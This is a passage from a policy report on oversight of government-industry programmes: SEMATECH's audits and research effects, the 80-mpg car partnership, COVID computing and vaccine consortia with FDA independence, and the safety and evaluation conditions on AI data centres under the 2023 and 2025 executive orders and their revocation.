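The law required an independent accountant to audit SEMATECH every year and GAO to review the audit. Before each federal payment, the accountant also had to certify that the members had paid their share. These checks turned up fairly small problems. In GAO's *Assessment of the Financial Audit for SEMATECH's Activities in 1991* (1992), five of the thirteen members that answered a survey said they had charged part of their contributions, at least $3.7 million in total, to other government contracts as overhead. This was legal, and the members had still paid at least half of the costs, but taxpayers were covering a little of the industry's half too. GAO had also found that DARPA's advance payments sometimes left SEMATECH with large unspent balances, and the Defense Department agreed to pay monthly instead of quarterly.

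The public could see much less. GAO left SEMATECH's financial statements out of its reports, including *Review of the Audit of SEMATECH's Financial Statements for 1993* (1994), because they contained proprietary information. The 1994 review found no material problems. Technical information that the department received in confidence was exempt from freedom-of-information requests. In December 1995, Congress repealed GAO's duty to review the audits, although federal funding was about to end by then.

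Congress had also wanted advice from outside the consortium, so it created a council of five officials and seven outside members to comment on SEMATECH's plans and report on its progress. Almost two years later the council had never met, because the Defense Secretary had not sent the president any names for the seven outside seats. Its first annual report still came out, prepared by a Commerce Department under secretary, and recommended another $100 million. Commerce officials also produced the next report, Mayer's *SEMATECH 1990* (1990).

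In 1993 Congress replaced the council with a new one of sixteen members, nine of them from chip makers, their suppliers and their customers. Its tasks included evaluating SEMATECH's role every year, and the council's running costs came out of SEMATECH's federal money. The council was therefore poorly placed to give an independent opinion, though the arrangement may have been sensible for planning research.

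### What the money bought

GAO judged in 1992 that SEMATECH had helped advance the industry's technology while protecting the government's interest in sound management. The consortium was on schedule to show by the end of the year that it could make state-of-the-art chips using only American equipment. But SEMATECH had originally promised to regain world leadership, and GAO expected parity in equipment at best. Japanese factories would still have lower costs because fewer of their chips were defective. GAO was also unsure whether another consortium could repeat the success, or what conditions it would need.

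Other causes could explain much of the American chip industry's recovery. The dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had weakened Japanese competition, and the market was moving from memory chips to microprocessors. In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) therefore asked the narrower question of whether members spent more or less on research than they would have without SEMATECH.

SEMATECH could have raised or lowered its members' total research spending. Some research benefits a company's competitors so much that the company won't pay for it alone. If SEMATECH committed its members to such research, their spending should rise. If it mostly let them share work that each would otherwise have paid for, their spending should fall. Irwin and Klenow thought only the first effect would justify a subsidy, since companies already have a reason to save money by sharing.

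Their model is simple enough to work through. Suppose that fourteen equal members each contribute 1% of their sales and that the government doubles the total. The joint research is then worth 28% of one member's sales. Let *θ* be the amount of its own research that a member can drop for each dollar of joint research. If joint and private research are perfect substitutes, the member's total spending, including its contribution, changes by

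1 − 28*θ* per cent of sales.

Irwin and Klenow used data from 1970 to 1993 on 71 firms, six of them SEMATECH members. They estimated that membership cut total research spending by about 1.4% of sales, or roughly $300 million a year. In the model, that makes *θ* about 0.09, which means a dollar of joint research would have replaced about nine cents of research at each company, or about $1.20 across all fourteen.

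The estimate is less reliable than it looks. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the results. Two sets of figures had been swapped in the published tables, and one estimate printed as a cut of 1.04 percentage points should have been about 0.01. Only 11 of the 71 firms were broad-based chip manufacturers like the six members, and 12 were not directly involved in making semiconductors. After adding 46 firms and five more years of data, Flamm and Wang still found some sign that members had cut research spending, but the margins of error were very wide.

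They also rejected the conclusion about subsidies. Sharing the cost of early research can make later projects worth doing, so it might increase a company's total research. Even when competitors gain nothing from an invention, the inventor may capture too little of its value to society to cover its cost. A fall in members' spending therefore doesn't show whether the public should have contributed.

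Link, Teece and Finan tried to calculate what members earned on a sample of projects completed by April 1993. Flamm and Wang explain that the companies had never tracked these benefits systematically, so the study relied on their guesses and counted a benefit as zero when a company declined to guess. It therefore probably understated the return to members, and it did not try to measure the return to society. Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million for about $17 million a year.

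Federal funding for SEMATECH ended in fiscal 1996 by mutual agreement, and the remaining members went on to pay more than they had before. This is the most convincing evidence that they found the research useful, but it also means they might have paid for it without a subsidy from the start.

### The firms outside

SEMATECH charged each member 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. A company with $20 million in sales would therefore have paid 5% of them, and one with $5 billion only 0.3%. Executives at smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more.

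Members also got better access to new machines. At first, a supplier that developed equipment with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Non-members and the suppliers themselves objected strongly, and SEMATECH dropped the rule in 1991. Members kept the right to order first, which Irwin and Klenow reckon was still worth a head start of six to nine months. The consortium also admitted only American-owned companies, and in 1988 it turned away a Japanese one with an American subsidiary. (Accounts differ on whether this was Hitachi or NEC.)

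These rules fit Stigler's theory that an industry will use public support to hold back newcomers, but the evidence of harm is limited. GAO interviewed executives at ten chip makers outside the consortium. Their companies had generally benefited only slightly or not at all, but five of the ten thought SEMATECH was at least moderately helping the American industry compete. Some large members also left, LSI Logic and Micron in 1992 and Harris in 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had shifted from improving chip-making to funding equipment companies.

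### The 80-mile-per-gallon car

On September 29, 1993, President Clinton and the heads of Chrysler, Ford and General Motors announced the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles. Its best-known goal was a family car that got up to 80 miles per gallon, about three times the mileage of a 1994 Ford Taurus. The car was supposed to match ordinary sedans in size, performance, safety and cost. The partners wanted concept cars by 2000 and production prototypes by 2004.

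Seven federal agencies took part, and the Commerce Department coordinated them. Each agency paid for its share out of its own programmes rather than a single budget, and the total came to well over $1 billion. Much of this money went to national laboratories and suppliers, while the carmakers mainly contributed work in their own laboratories.

A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the programme seven times between 1994 and 2001. In its early reports, the committee complained that nobody on the government side had enough authority over the scattered budgets. It mostly took the goals as given and assessed whether the engineering could meet them.

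By 2000 each company had a concept car, a hybrid that combined an electric motor with a small diesel engine. General Motors' Precept reached about 80 miles per gallon, and Ford's Prodigy and DaimlerChrysler's ESX3 reached about 72. But the cars were too expensive, and DaimlerChrysler estimated that its model would cost $7,500 more than an ordinary car. Diesel engines also had trouble meeting new limits on air pollution, and Americans were increasingly buying sport utility vehicles instead of family sedans. In 2001 the reviewers advised the partners to reconsider their goals.

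In January 2002 the Bush administration replaced the partnership with FreedomCAR, a research programme centred on hydrogen fuel cells. The partnership's production prototypes were still two years away, and no carmaker had promised to sell any car developed under it.

### Did the partnership replace regulation?

Federal law already required each carmaker's new cars to average at least 27.5 miles per gallon, a standard that had not changed since 1990. Clinton had supported a target of 40 during the 1992 campaign, but the carmakers opposed it, and his administration pursued the partnership instead of a tougher standard for cars. In 1994 the Transportation Department began to consider a higher standard for light trucks, which include sport utility vehicles. In late 1995 Congress barred the department from spending money on changing the standards, and it renewed the ban every year through fiscal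 2001. The carmakers supported the ban and presented joint research as a better way to save fuel.

The charge that the partnership substituted for regulation is strongest for its first two years, when the administration could have proposed a higher fuel-economy standard for cars but did not. After 1995 the obstacle was Congress, which might well have frozen the standard even without the partnership. In 1990, three years before the partnership began, a Senate filibuster had already stopped a bill to raise fuel economy by about 40%.

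Daniel Sperling, a transport researcher at the University of California, Davis, thought the partnership was a political bargain from the start, in which the carmakers wanted relief from regulation and the administration wanted progress without a fight. He also criticised it for giving the leading role to companies that were doing well out of existing technology, and for setting deadlines that favoured diesel hybrids over ideas that would take longer. He thought public research money would do more good at universities and small technology companies, and would work best alongside regulation.

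The partnership may have had its largest effect on companies it left out. Sperling described a "boomerang effect" in which Toyota and Honda saw the American programme as a threat and sped up their own work on hybrids. Toyota began selling the Prius in Japan in 1997, and Honda brought the Insight to the United States in 1999. The first hybrid from any of the three American partners, a Ford, went on sale in 2004. If Sperling is right, the programme helped put efficient cars on the road, though largely through competition that nobody had planned.

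Defenders replied that the partnership had never suspended a rule. They argued that existing fuel standards stayed in force, and that research was better than nothing when petrol was cheap and Congress was unlikely to pass tougher standards. Their best evidence is that the EPA, which belonged to the partnership but had its own legal duty to control air pollution, issued strict new limits on nitrogen oxides in 1999. Diesel engines produce large amounts of these gases, so the limits hurt the diesel prototypes that the partners favoured.

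Still, a research programme can be a poor replacement for a rule even when it works. Suppose a modest standard raises the average vehicle from 20 to 25 miles per gallon, saving 10 gallons per vehicle every 1,000 miles. Replacing a 27-mile-per-gallon sedan with one that gets 80 saves about 24.5 gallons over the same distance, so the new sedan would have to replace about 41% of all vehicles to save as much fuel as the standard. A concept car that isn't sold saves no fuel. The average fuel economy of new American cars and light trucks was lower in 2001 than in 1987, mainly because buyers had moved to larger vehicles.

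Some people still hope that consortia will make regulation unnecessary. In *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, Poster, Postek and colleagues (2022) use SEMATECH as one model for a consortium of companies that make ultraviolet disinfection equipment. They suggest that it should help develop voluntary standards, which could remove the need for most federal rules on the same subject. Their case is stronger than the carmakers' was, because hospitals don't have good tests of how well these devices work, and a consortium could help develop better ones. Fuel economy was already easy to measure, and the dispute was over how much of it the government should require.

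### Control, capture and accountability

The government could stop funding either programme, but that threat gave it little influence over what the companies did. The $100 million a year it gave SEMATECH was less than 5% of the $2.2 billion that the members in Irwin and Klenow's sample alone spent on research in 1991. That was enough for DARPA to get a better research plan, which the members had little reason to resist, but probably not enough to make them delay a profitable product. Congress asked SEMATECH's advisory council to study ways of recovering federal money, but did not write a clawback into the law. The carmakers had even less to lose, since much of the federal money went to others and they had not committed to building the car.

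Lock-in was not a serious problem in either case. SEMATECH's officials did suggest that federal support should continue until one of the largest members left because it no longer saw enough benefit, which would have let the recipients decide when the subsidy ended. GAO pointed out that the government had set no criteria of its own. DARPA proposed to stop reserving money for SEMATECH and instead fund the best research projects wherever they were. The government could withdraw because its own daily work did not run on SEMATECH's machines, and the same was true of the car programme.

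There is also little sign of capture in the strict sense. Neither DARPA nor the Commerce Department regulated its partners. The EPA did, and it acted against their interests. The carmakers won their clearest victory over regulation, the freeze on fuel standards, in Congress. A regulator can be independent of the industry and still be unable to act if legislators take away its funding for the job.

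Outsiders could learn a fair amount about both programmes. GAO tracked SEMATECH's finances closely, and the National Research Council published frank engineering reviews of the cars. Neither reviewer could impose a penalty, and both mainly judged the partners against goals the partners had helped to choose. GAO's first lesson from SEMATECH was that companies should lead a consortium because they know their own needs best. That is good advice for making better chips, but it does not apply to safety conditions, which may require companies to do things they would rather not.

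## 2020–2021: pandemic computing and vaccine consortia

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government relied on one consortium that gave researchers free time on supercomputers and another, made up of defence suppliers, whose private manager signed several of the largest vaccine contracts. Only the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could approve a vaccine, so 2020 was a test of whether a regulator could stay independent while its own government paid for the product.

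### A supercomputing consortium in a week

The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium began as an idea at IBM. Darío Gil, then head of IBM's research division, brought it to the White House science office on March 17, 2020. President Trump announced the consortium five days later, and its first project started on March 26. Gil later took charge of the Energy Department's Genesis Mission.

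Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, describe it from the inside, since they helped to run it. The founders were IBM, the White House office, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, NASA and two universities joined within days. The consortium grew to 43 members, whose machines could together perform more than 600 petaflops, or 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. That was an enormous amount of computing for science, but at full speed it would still have taken about five years to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that usually trigger proposed AI reporting rules. (The comparison is rough, because AI training uses less precise arithmetic.)

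Members accepted a short statement of intent instead of signing a formal legal agreement. Under it, each would provide computing for free and at its own risk, without trying to influence or restrict the others. Paul Dabbar, then an Energy Department under secretary, called the consortium "basically a volunteer organization" in Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2020). It had no regulatory role and gave the government no leverage over the companies, which donated computing rather than receiving it.

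Researchers applied through a system that the National Science Foundation already used to allocate supercomputer time. Scientists judged each proposal on its likely benefit, its feasibility, the team's experience, and how much it needed a supercomputer. A second group, drawn from the members that supplied the computers, matched each successful project to a suitable machine. The machine's host then ran its own approval process, which typically took a day or two. The executive board, which Gil chaired and which included the big cloud companies, had the final say.

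By late 2021 the consortium had reviewed more than 200 proposals and supported over 115 projects. One team identified three existing drugs that made live coronavirus less infectious, and two of them went into clinical trials. A team at Duke University modelled how to split a ventilator between patients and then applied to the FDA for emergency authorisation.

Brase and colleagues describe the consortium's direct, near-term effect on the pandemic as mixed. The consortium did well in basic science and early drug research but less well in patient care, where researchers had less experience with supercomputers and struggled to get data. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) adds that organisers should have contacted the health agencies earlier. Without formal agreements, the consortium could only support work that researchers would publish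 openly, which excluded much of the drug companies' own research. Diverting the machines to pandemic work also delayed other science.

These assessments are frank but not independent. Barbara Helland and Manish Parashar, who helped to run the consortium, co-wrote both. The organisers also never connected the members' machines to a shared accounting system, so they lacked good data on how much computing the projects had used. That matters little when the computing is donated, but it would be a serious problem for a programme that had to justify public money or enforce conditions.

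A White House organiser's account for the Belfer Center attributes the consortium's speed partly to trust built through years of joint work. However, *Pandemic Informatics* (2020), a paper by computing researchers, raises concerns about relying on improvisation, since any delay can be critical in a pandemic. The government responded by proposing a permanent reserve of computing with agreements negotiated in advance. In 2024 the reserve still needed formal policies and procedures, according to IDA, a research institute that ran a practice exercise for it.

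### The company in the middle

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long set of rules on subjects ranging from competition to company ethics. Congress lets some agencies instead use "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from these rules. GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) explains that the two sides can negotiate the terms from scratch. This can attract companies that would refuse the usual terms on accounting or intellectual property.

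These agreements made up 2% of spending commitments at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services (HHS) in 2019. By March 2021 they made up about 23% of the three departments' pandemic commitments, or $12.5 billion. Much of the money went to Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between HHS and the Defense Department to develop, manufacture, and buy vaccines.

About $7.2 billion passed through Advanced Technology International (ATI), a non-profit that manages consortia of government suppliers. In 2016 the Army had signed a 20-year agreement with ATI for a consortium working on medical defences against chemical, biological and nuclear threats. In 2020 it used the same agreement to buy vaccines. ATI sent the Army's request for proposals to the consortium's members and checked that their replies were complete. Federal officials chose the winners. ATI then signed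 agreements with those companies and passed on the money. (The Genesis Mission Consortium also has an outside manager.)

Four vaccine makers got most of the money: Pfizer ($2.03 billion), Sanofi ($1.8 billion), Novavax ($1.6 billion) and Johnson & Johnson's Janssen ($1 billion). ATI, the middleman, received only about 0.12% of the total, or roughly $9 million, for its services and waived its usual fixed fee, so the size of its cut was not the main concern.

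Officials defended the arrangement as fast, and the six vaccine agreements that followed a pandemic request for proposals took a median of 54 days to award. But urgency and the existing agreement with ATI probably explain more of that speed than the exemption from ordinary contracting rules. In an earlier GAO sample, the Defense Department's other transaction agreements for prototypes took a median of nearly ten months, about as long as ordinary weapons contracts. The government also used ordinary contracts to give Moderna $5.3 billion and to buy another 200 million doses from Pfizer.

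### Secret contracts and missing terms

When the broadcaster NPR asked HHS for the Novavax contract, the department replied that it had "no records". HHS was jointly running Operation Warp Speed, but the contract was between Novavax and ATI. NPR's *How Operation Warp Speed's Big Vaccine Contracts Could Stay Secret* (2020) revealed the arrangement that September. Representative Lloyd Doggett, who had been working on a bill to create a public database of pandemic spending, told NPR (2020) that he and his colleagues had not known that some of the largest contracts went through a third party.

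The federal contract database was not much help, because it listed ATI as the recipient of the whole $7.2 billion. A pandemic relief law also allowed the Defense Department to notify Congress after signing prototype agreements worth more than $500 million, instead of the usual 30 days before. The department did tell the defence committees about each of its five vaccine awards within a week.

Two campaign groups, Knowledge Ecology International and Public Citizen, sued for the contracts. HHS released some of the ATI agreements in early November. Investors could read Novavax's agreement before HHS had published it, because the company had attached it to a routine filing with the securities regulator (NPR, 2020).

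HHS also blacked out parts of Moderna's contract, an ordinary one made directly with the government, so ATI was not the only reason for the secrecy. The radio station WJCT reported from Moderna's own disclosures that one of the hidden terms was a $300 million bonus if the FDA cleared the company's vaccine by January 31, 2021. One part of the government was thus paying Moderna for a quick decision by another part, and the public needed to see terms like this.

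Some agreements also weakened the government's rights. Under the Bayh-Dole Act, the government can "march in" and let other companies use an invention it helped to fund, for example if the original company fails to make it available. Knowledge Ecology International found that agreements with Johnson & Johnson, AstraZeneca and two other companies kept only two of the law's four grounds for marching in. In a fifth agreement, with Regeneron, HHS redacted the grounds.

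Cutting back march-in rights reduced the government's leverage over companies. But the early agreements that NPR describes as weakened had not gone through ATI, so the weaker terms more likely came from negotiating agreements from scratch. Moderna's ordinary contract kept the standard march-in clause. ATI's former chief operating officer argued that its agreements often contained similar protections in different words, but outsiders could not check this until they saw the agreements.

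GAO worried about ATI's influence as well as secrecy. ATI analysed some members' proposed costs, and an Army official who reviewed that work acknowledged his office was short of contracting staff. Federal policy calls for closer supervision when a contractor's work is this close to the government's decisions. Officials had not documented any analysis of the risk for the six ATI agreements GAO examined. GAO did not report that ATI had swayed an award, so its findings are evidence of weak supervision rather than capture.

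The problem extended well beyond vaccines. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2022) counted more than $24 billion in prototype awards through consortia from 2019 to 2021, nearly two-thirds of all the money the Defense Department committed to such agreements. Four organisations managed most of the department's 28 consortia. Since June 2022, the federal database has been able to record which members are doing the work, but in September 2025, according to GAO, the department was still planning guidance on supervising the managers.

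### The FDA's separate authority

Operation Warp Speed paid companies to manufacture vaccines while trials were under way. Rappler put the program's total spending at more than $30 billion, some of it on vaccines that the FDA had not authorised. The FDA is part of HHS, but unlike the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff, FDA reviewers did not work for the body promoting the product.

The separation was untidy at first. Peter Marks, the head of the FDA's vaccine centre, helped conceive Warp Speed and briefly joined it. Becker's Hospital Review's *2 FDA officials recuse themselves from COVID-19 vaccine approvals* reported that he and a colleague would stay out of the FDA's vaccine decisions. Marks left the programme after several days. According to an official memo, the programme had enough other experts, but a source quoted by Fierce Pharma said he "quit in disgust". He then returned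 to the FDA and oversaw its review of the vaccines.

The best account of what happened next comes from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a Democratic-led House panel. It relied heavily on an interview with Stephen Hahn, then the FDA commissioner, who had an obvious interest in showing that he had stood firm. But emails, text messages and Trump's tweets support much of the story.

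The FDA resisted pressure over hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug Trump had promoted. It withdrew the drug's emergency authorisation in June 2020, after evidence showed the drug did not work against COVID-19 and might be dangerous. A White House volunteer then drafted a request to restore the authorisation and arranged for a hospital group to submit it, but the FDA refused.

The FDA did less well with convalescent plasma, a treatment made from the blood of recovered patients. Officials at the National Institutes of Health thought the evidence was too thin, while Trump accused the FDA of stalling. The agency authorised plasma on August 23, the day before the Republican convention. At a hurried White House press conference, FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn badly overstated the benefits, and he later apologised. Hahn said the FDA had already been close to a decision, so the timing alone does not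 prove that pressure changed the decision.

The dispute over vaccines was about safety data. The FDA wanted companies to follow trial participants for a median of at least two months after their final dose. To meet that standard by the November 3 election, half the participants would have needed their final dose by about September 4, even if the review took no time. The FDA sent its draft guidance to the White House in September. Mark Meadows, Trump's chief of staff, and other officials objected to the two-month follow-up and blocked the document for weeks.

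On October 6 the FDA put the same advice in an appendix to briefing papers for its outside advisory committee. The agency told the White House but did not ask permission. Meadows called Hahn later that day to say the formal guidance now had approval.

The FDA had several advantages in this dispute. It had told the companies about the two-month standard over the summer, while they were designing their trials. The White House could delay a document but could not produce the missing data. The advisory committee also gave the FDA a public outlet it controlled. The companies had their own reasons to want a credible review, and in September nine of them had promised not to seek authorisation before large trials showed their vaccines were safe and effective. AI developers have less reason to welcome a strict regulator, since they can win customers without one.

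Spreading the money across several vaccines probably helped too, because refusing one would have been expensive and embarrassing but would not have ended the programme.

The pressure returned in December, after Pfizer applied. The advisory committee met on December 10, and that evening Hahn told Meadows that the FDA had decided to go ahead. The next day Trump demanded on Twitter that Hahn release the vaccines immediately. The press reported that Meadows told Hahn to resign if the authorisation did not come by the end of the day. Hahn recalled only an unfinished remark that might have been about his job. The FDA authorised the vaccine that day. Since the agency had already decided to do so, the threat probably affected the timing more than the outcome.

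Hahn still thought the FDA's position was too weak. He told the subcommittee that the government should seriously consider making the agency independent of HHS, because officials above it could reverse scientific decisions or replace the people making them. In March 2025, under a new health secretary, HHS told Marks to resign or be fired, according to a Washington Post report cited in CIDRAP's *Ouster of top FDA vaccine official prompts concern from lawmakers, scientists*.

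## 2023 to July 2025: safety conditions on AI data centres, written and revoked

In 2023 no American agency had the power to hold back an AI model, as the FDA could hold back a vaccine it had not approved, so the Biden administration sought influence over the computing used to build AI models. It first required developers to report their largest training runs. In January 2025 it also offered them federal land for data centres, on terms that included security rules and model evaluations. By the end of July 2025 the Trump administration had revoked both measures.

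### Why compute is easier to regulate than models

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for this approach. Data, algorithms and finished models are hard to control because people can copy them easily. Chips are physical objects, and the paper identifies four properties that make them useful for regulation. Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of power. Chips are excludable, meaning a supplier or government can deny someone access to them. Computing power is quantifiable, so regulators can set numerical thresholds. Finally, a few companies dominate the main steps in making AI chips.

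A government that knows where the chips are can estimate who is able to train a frontier model, steer computing towards some uses, and deny it to a firm that breaks the rules. Some of the tools Sastry and colleagues discussed were still speculative, such as blocking a training run until several parties approve it. They disagreed about which of the tools would be desirable. Five of the nineteen listed an affiliation with OpenAI, a likely target of any such rules.

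Some of this case has grown stronger since 2024. Epoch AI, which has no official powers, can now find the largest data centres using satellite images, though it often can't identify who uses them. Frontier developers have also kept buying more compute.

The link between an amount of compute and a model's abilities has weakened. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which did about as well as leading American models on many tests. It uses 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for each token, a word or piece of a word, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the main run needed roughly

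6 × (3.7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.48 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

That is about a thirtieth of the usual 10<sup>26</sup> reporting threshold. Developers have also learned to improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, which a count of training compute does not include.

Sastry and colleagues had listed better algorithms among the limits of their approach and advised governments to revisit their controls periodically, but this is hard to do well. If officials leave a threshold alone, it covers more and more ordinary models as the frontier advances. If they raise it to follow the frontier, they stop checking models for a dangerous ability just as many firms can afford to build models that have it. Compute is still a decent way to identify the few firms at the frontier, but it is a poor measure of what their models can do.

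### The 2023 reporting rule

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and to share their safety test results. It also covered computing clusters able to perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, which at full speed would reach the training threshold in about twelve days. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that training GPT-4 took only about a fifth of the threshold, so the rule was aimed at future models.

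The reporting duties were based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. They therefore applied to every firm above the threshold, whether or not it had taken public money or land.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. *Race to build more AI infrastructure dominates tech* (Lazzaro, 2025) lists the repeal and the launch of Stargate among Trump's first acts. The reporting rule had lasted less than fifteen months. Neither creating nor ending it required a vote in Congress.

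### What the January 2025 order asked of developers

Six days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). It directed the Defense and Energy departments each to find, if possible, at least three sites where companies could build frontier AI data centres. The departments had until the end of March to invite bids and until the end of June to name winners. The data centres were meant to be fully operational by the end of 2027.

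A winner could own its data centre but would lease the land. The order listed ten kinds of lease term, four of which bore on oversight:

- **Security.** Companies had to follow standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. These covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as well as buildings and chips. The Commerce Department would choose the standards through its standards agency and the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI in June 2025.
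- **Evaluation.** Companies had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the institute to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on models. This included models that a company had trained elsewhere and only ran or stored at the site.
- **Investors.** Companies had to report who was financing the site and the models on it, and to limit the role of anyone the departments considered a security concern.
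- **Government use.** Companies had to help with regular assessments of what their models meant for national security. Where appropriate, they also had to offer the government those models for national-security work, on terms no worse than market rates.

Other terms required the company to pay all the costs, including rent at market value, and to match its electricity use hour by hour with new clean power. It also had to offer spare computing capacity to small firms and use, or plan to use, some American-made chips.

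The order's evaluation term did not specify how much access the institute would get, or whether it would see a model before release. Nothing obliged a company to delay or change a model that did badly in the tests. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of the White House's account, evaluators would look for a model's potential to advance national-security objectives as well as for its risks.

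The evaluation term also left a gap because it bound a data centre's owner and operator, which could be different companies, but not developers who only rented machines there. A company that rents out machines usually has no right to hand over its customer's model. The departments could have closed the gap by making every developer on the site sign too, but the order did not require it.

### Who would have enforced it

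The departments that signed the leases would have had to enforce them, since the institute had no authority over federal land. They could also leave out any term they judged inconsistent with national security or the public interest. The order mentioned penalties only where it gave the Defense Department a year to write regulations, with "appropriate penalties", to protect the computing hardware on its sites. The Energy Department was to impose much the same requirements as far as the law allowed.

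The order set no fine for refusing an evaluation and included no clawback, so under ordinary lease law the final sanction would presumably have been to end the lease. That would be ruinous at Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt. No company would expect a department to impose it over a late or incomplete test, especially since both departments had a deadline for getting the sites running and wanted the models for their own work. In the earlier formula, *S* was enormous but *p* was probably close to zero for anything short of a scandal, so a scale of modest fines would have been a more credible threat.

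Outsiders could not have sued to enforce the order either, because, like most executive orders, it created no legally enforceable rights against the government.

A developer would also have weighed all ten terms together, so each unrelated demand would have left the government with less leverage for the others. IFP, a think tank that favours faster building, complained in early 2025 that the clean-power rule would put American sites at a disadvantage. If a federal site were worth $3 billion more to a developer than its best private alternative, and clean power cost an extra $2.5 billion, only $500 million would be left to cover every other condition, including the safety ones.

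### The order that replaced it

Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025, after 190 days, and replaced it with the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Executive Order 14318, 2025).

| Subject | January 2025 (Order 14141) | July 2025 (Order 14318) |
|---|---|---|
| Projects covered | Frontier AI data centres on Defense and Energy land | AI data centres needing more than 100 megawatts, and many projects supplying their power and equipment |
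| Money | Developer pays; agencies study whether loans could help | Loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements |
| Permits | Priority handling, with a goal of finishing by the end of 2025 | New exemptions from environmental review, faster schedules, revised pollution rules |
| Security | Required standards for sites, chips and model weights | No standards for developers; leases on military bases subject to security considerations |
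| Model evaluation | Memorandum with the AI Safety Institute | None |
| Investors | Disclosure and limits | None |
| Government use of models | Access at market rates or better | None |
| Power | New clean power, matched hourly | No clean-power rule; support extends to gas, coal and nuclear equipment |
| Small firms | Help with bidding; access to spare computing | None |
| Penalties | Under future rules on hardware security | None |
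| Rights outsiders can enforce | None | None |

The July order greatly increased the support the government could offer or withhold, but dropped almost everything Biden had asked for in return. It did not forbid conditions, so an official negotiating a particular loan or lease could still ask for model evaluations, but without any instruction from the president to do so.

One clause of the order might even discourage agencies from attaching safety conditions to aid. Under the order, federal aid does not trigger review under the main environmental statute if the agency lacks substantial control over how the recipient uses it. The order presumes that an agency lacks this control when its aid covers less than half of a project's cost. An agency could therefore put $4.9 billion into a $10 billion data centre and still be presumed to lack substantial control. Detailed conditions on the models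 inside could help the project's opponents argue that the agency did have control.

### What happened on federal land

Neither department appears to have signed a lease under Biden's order. The U.S. Department of Energy chose four sites to take forward only after the revocation, citing the July order: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The department's nuclear weapons agency, NNSA (2025), invited proposals for Savannah River on September 30, ten weeks after the revocation. If a company had signed a lease before July, the conditions in it would probably have survived, because revoking an order does not change contracts already signed.

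The later terms are mostly about energy and money. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* offered long-term leases in Idaho that applicants would fund entirely, and gave priority to projects with new kinds of power generation and storage. At Oak Ridge the department barred certain "entities of concern" and asked about foreign connections, so Biden's interest in who was behind a project survived in some form. In July 2026 the NNSA chose Amentum, a government contractor, to negotiate a phased lease for a one-gigawatt data centre at Savannah River (NNSA, 2026).

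Paducah has the most detailed public terms, published in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Brookfield, an investment company, will develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. NextEra Energy plans 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries, more than the campus needs, so that the surplus can go to the regional grid. The partners expect to spend over $100 billion of private money and finish in 2031.

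None of the announced terms covers model testing or the protection of model weights, though the lease could contain unpublished terms. The only outside approval mentioned is from Kentucky's utility regulator, which must agree to the electricity contract. Brookfield is a landlord rather than an AI developer, so even Biden's evaluation term might not have covered the companies that will train or run models there.

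Withdrawing support from Paducah would be politically difficult. The department expects the project to create 8,000 construction jobs, and Andy Barr, a Kentucky congressman, said he had personally pressed the energy secretary for it.

### Stargate

Stargate attracted far more attention than any of these sites, although the government had a smaller part in it. Trump announced it at the White House on January 21, 2025, the day after he revoked the reporting rule. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, said they would invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years. Lazzaro noted that the plan seemed to bundle deals already under way, including a Texas data centre that Oracle had apparently been building for some time, and that the source of much of the money was unclear.

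Stargate was to be privately funded, and the government's main contribution at the launch was its endorsement. In March 2026, the government formed a firmer tie with one of the partners, SoftBank. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) describes a plan with SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio to redevelop federal land at Portsmouth, another former uranium enrichment plant, in southern Ohio, on a scale of 10 gigawatts. Newsday (2026) reported that SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle had promised a Midwestern site for Stargate the previous autumn, but it is unclear whether Portsmouth will serve that venture. If it does, the government will be able to use the land, as well as its endorsement, in bargaining with the partners.

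Much of Stargate's planned seven gigawatts had not yet been built in late 2026. No Stargate site was larger than Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in Indiana, the largest in Epoch AI's November ranking at about one gigawatt. A separate project in the United Arab Emirates also used the Stargate name.

### Trading faster power for better security

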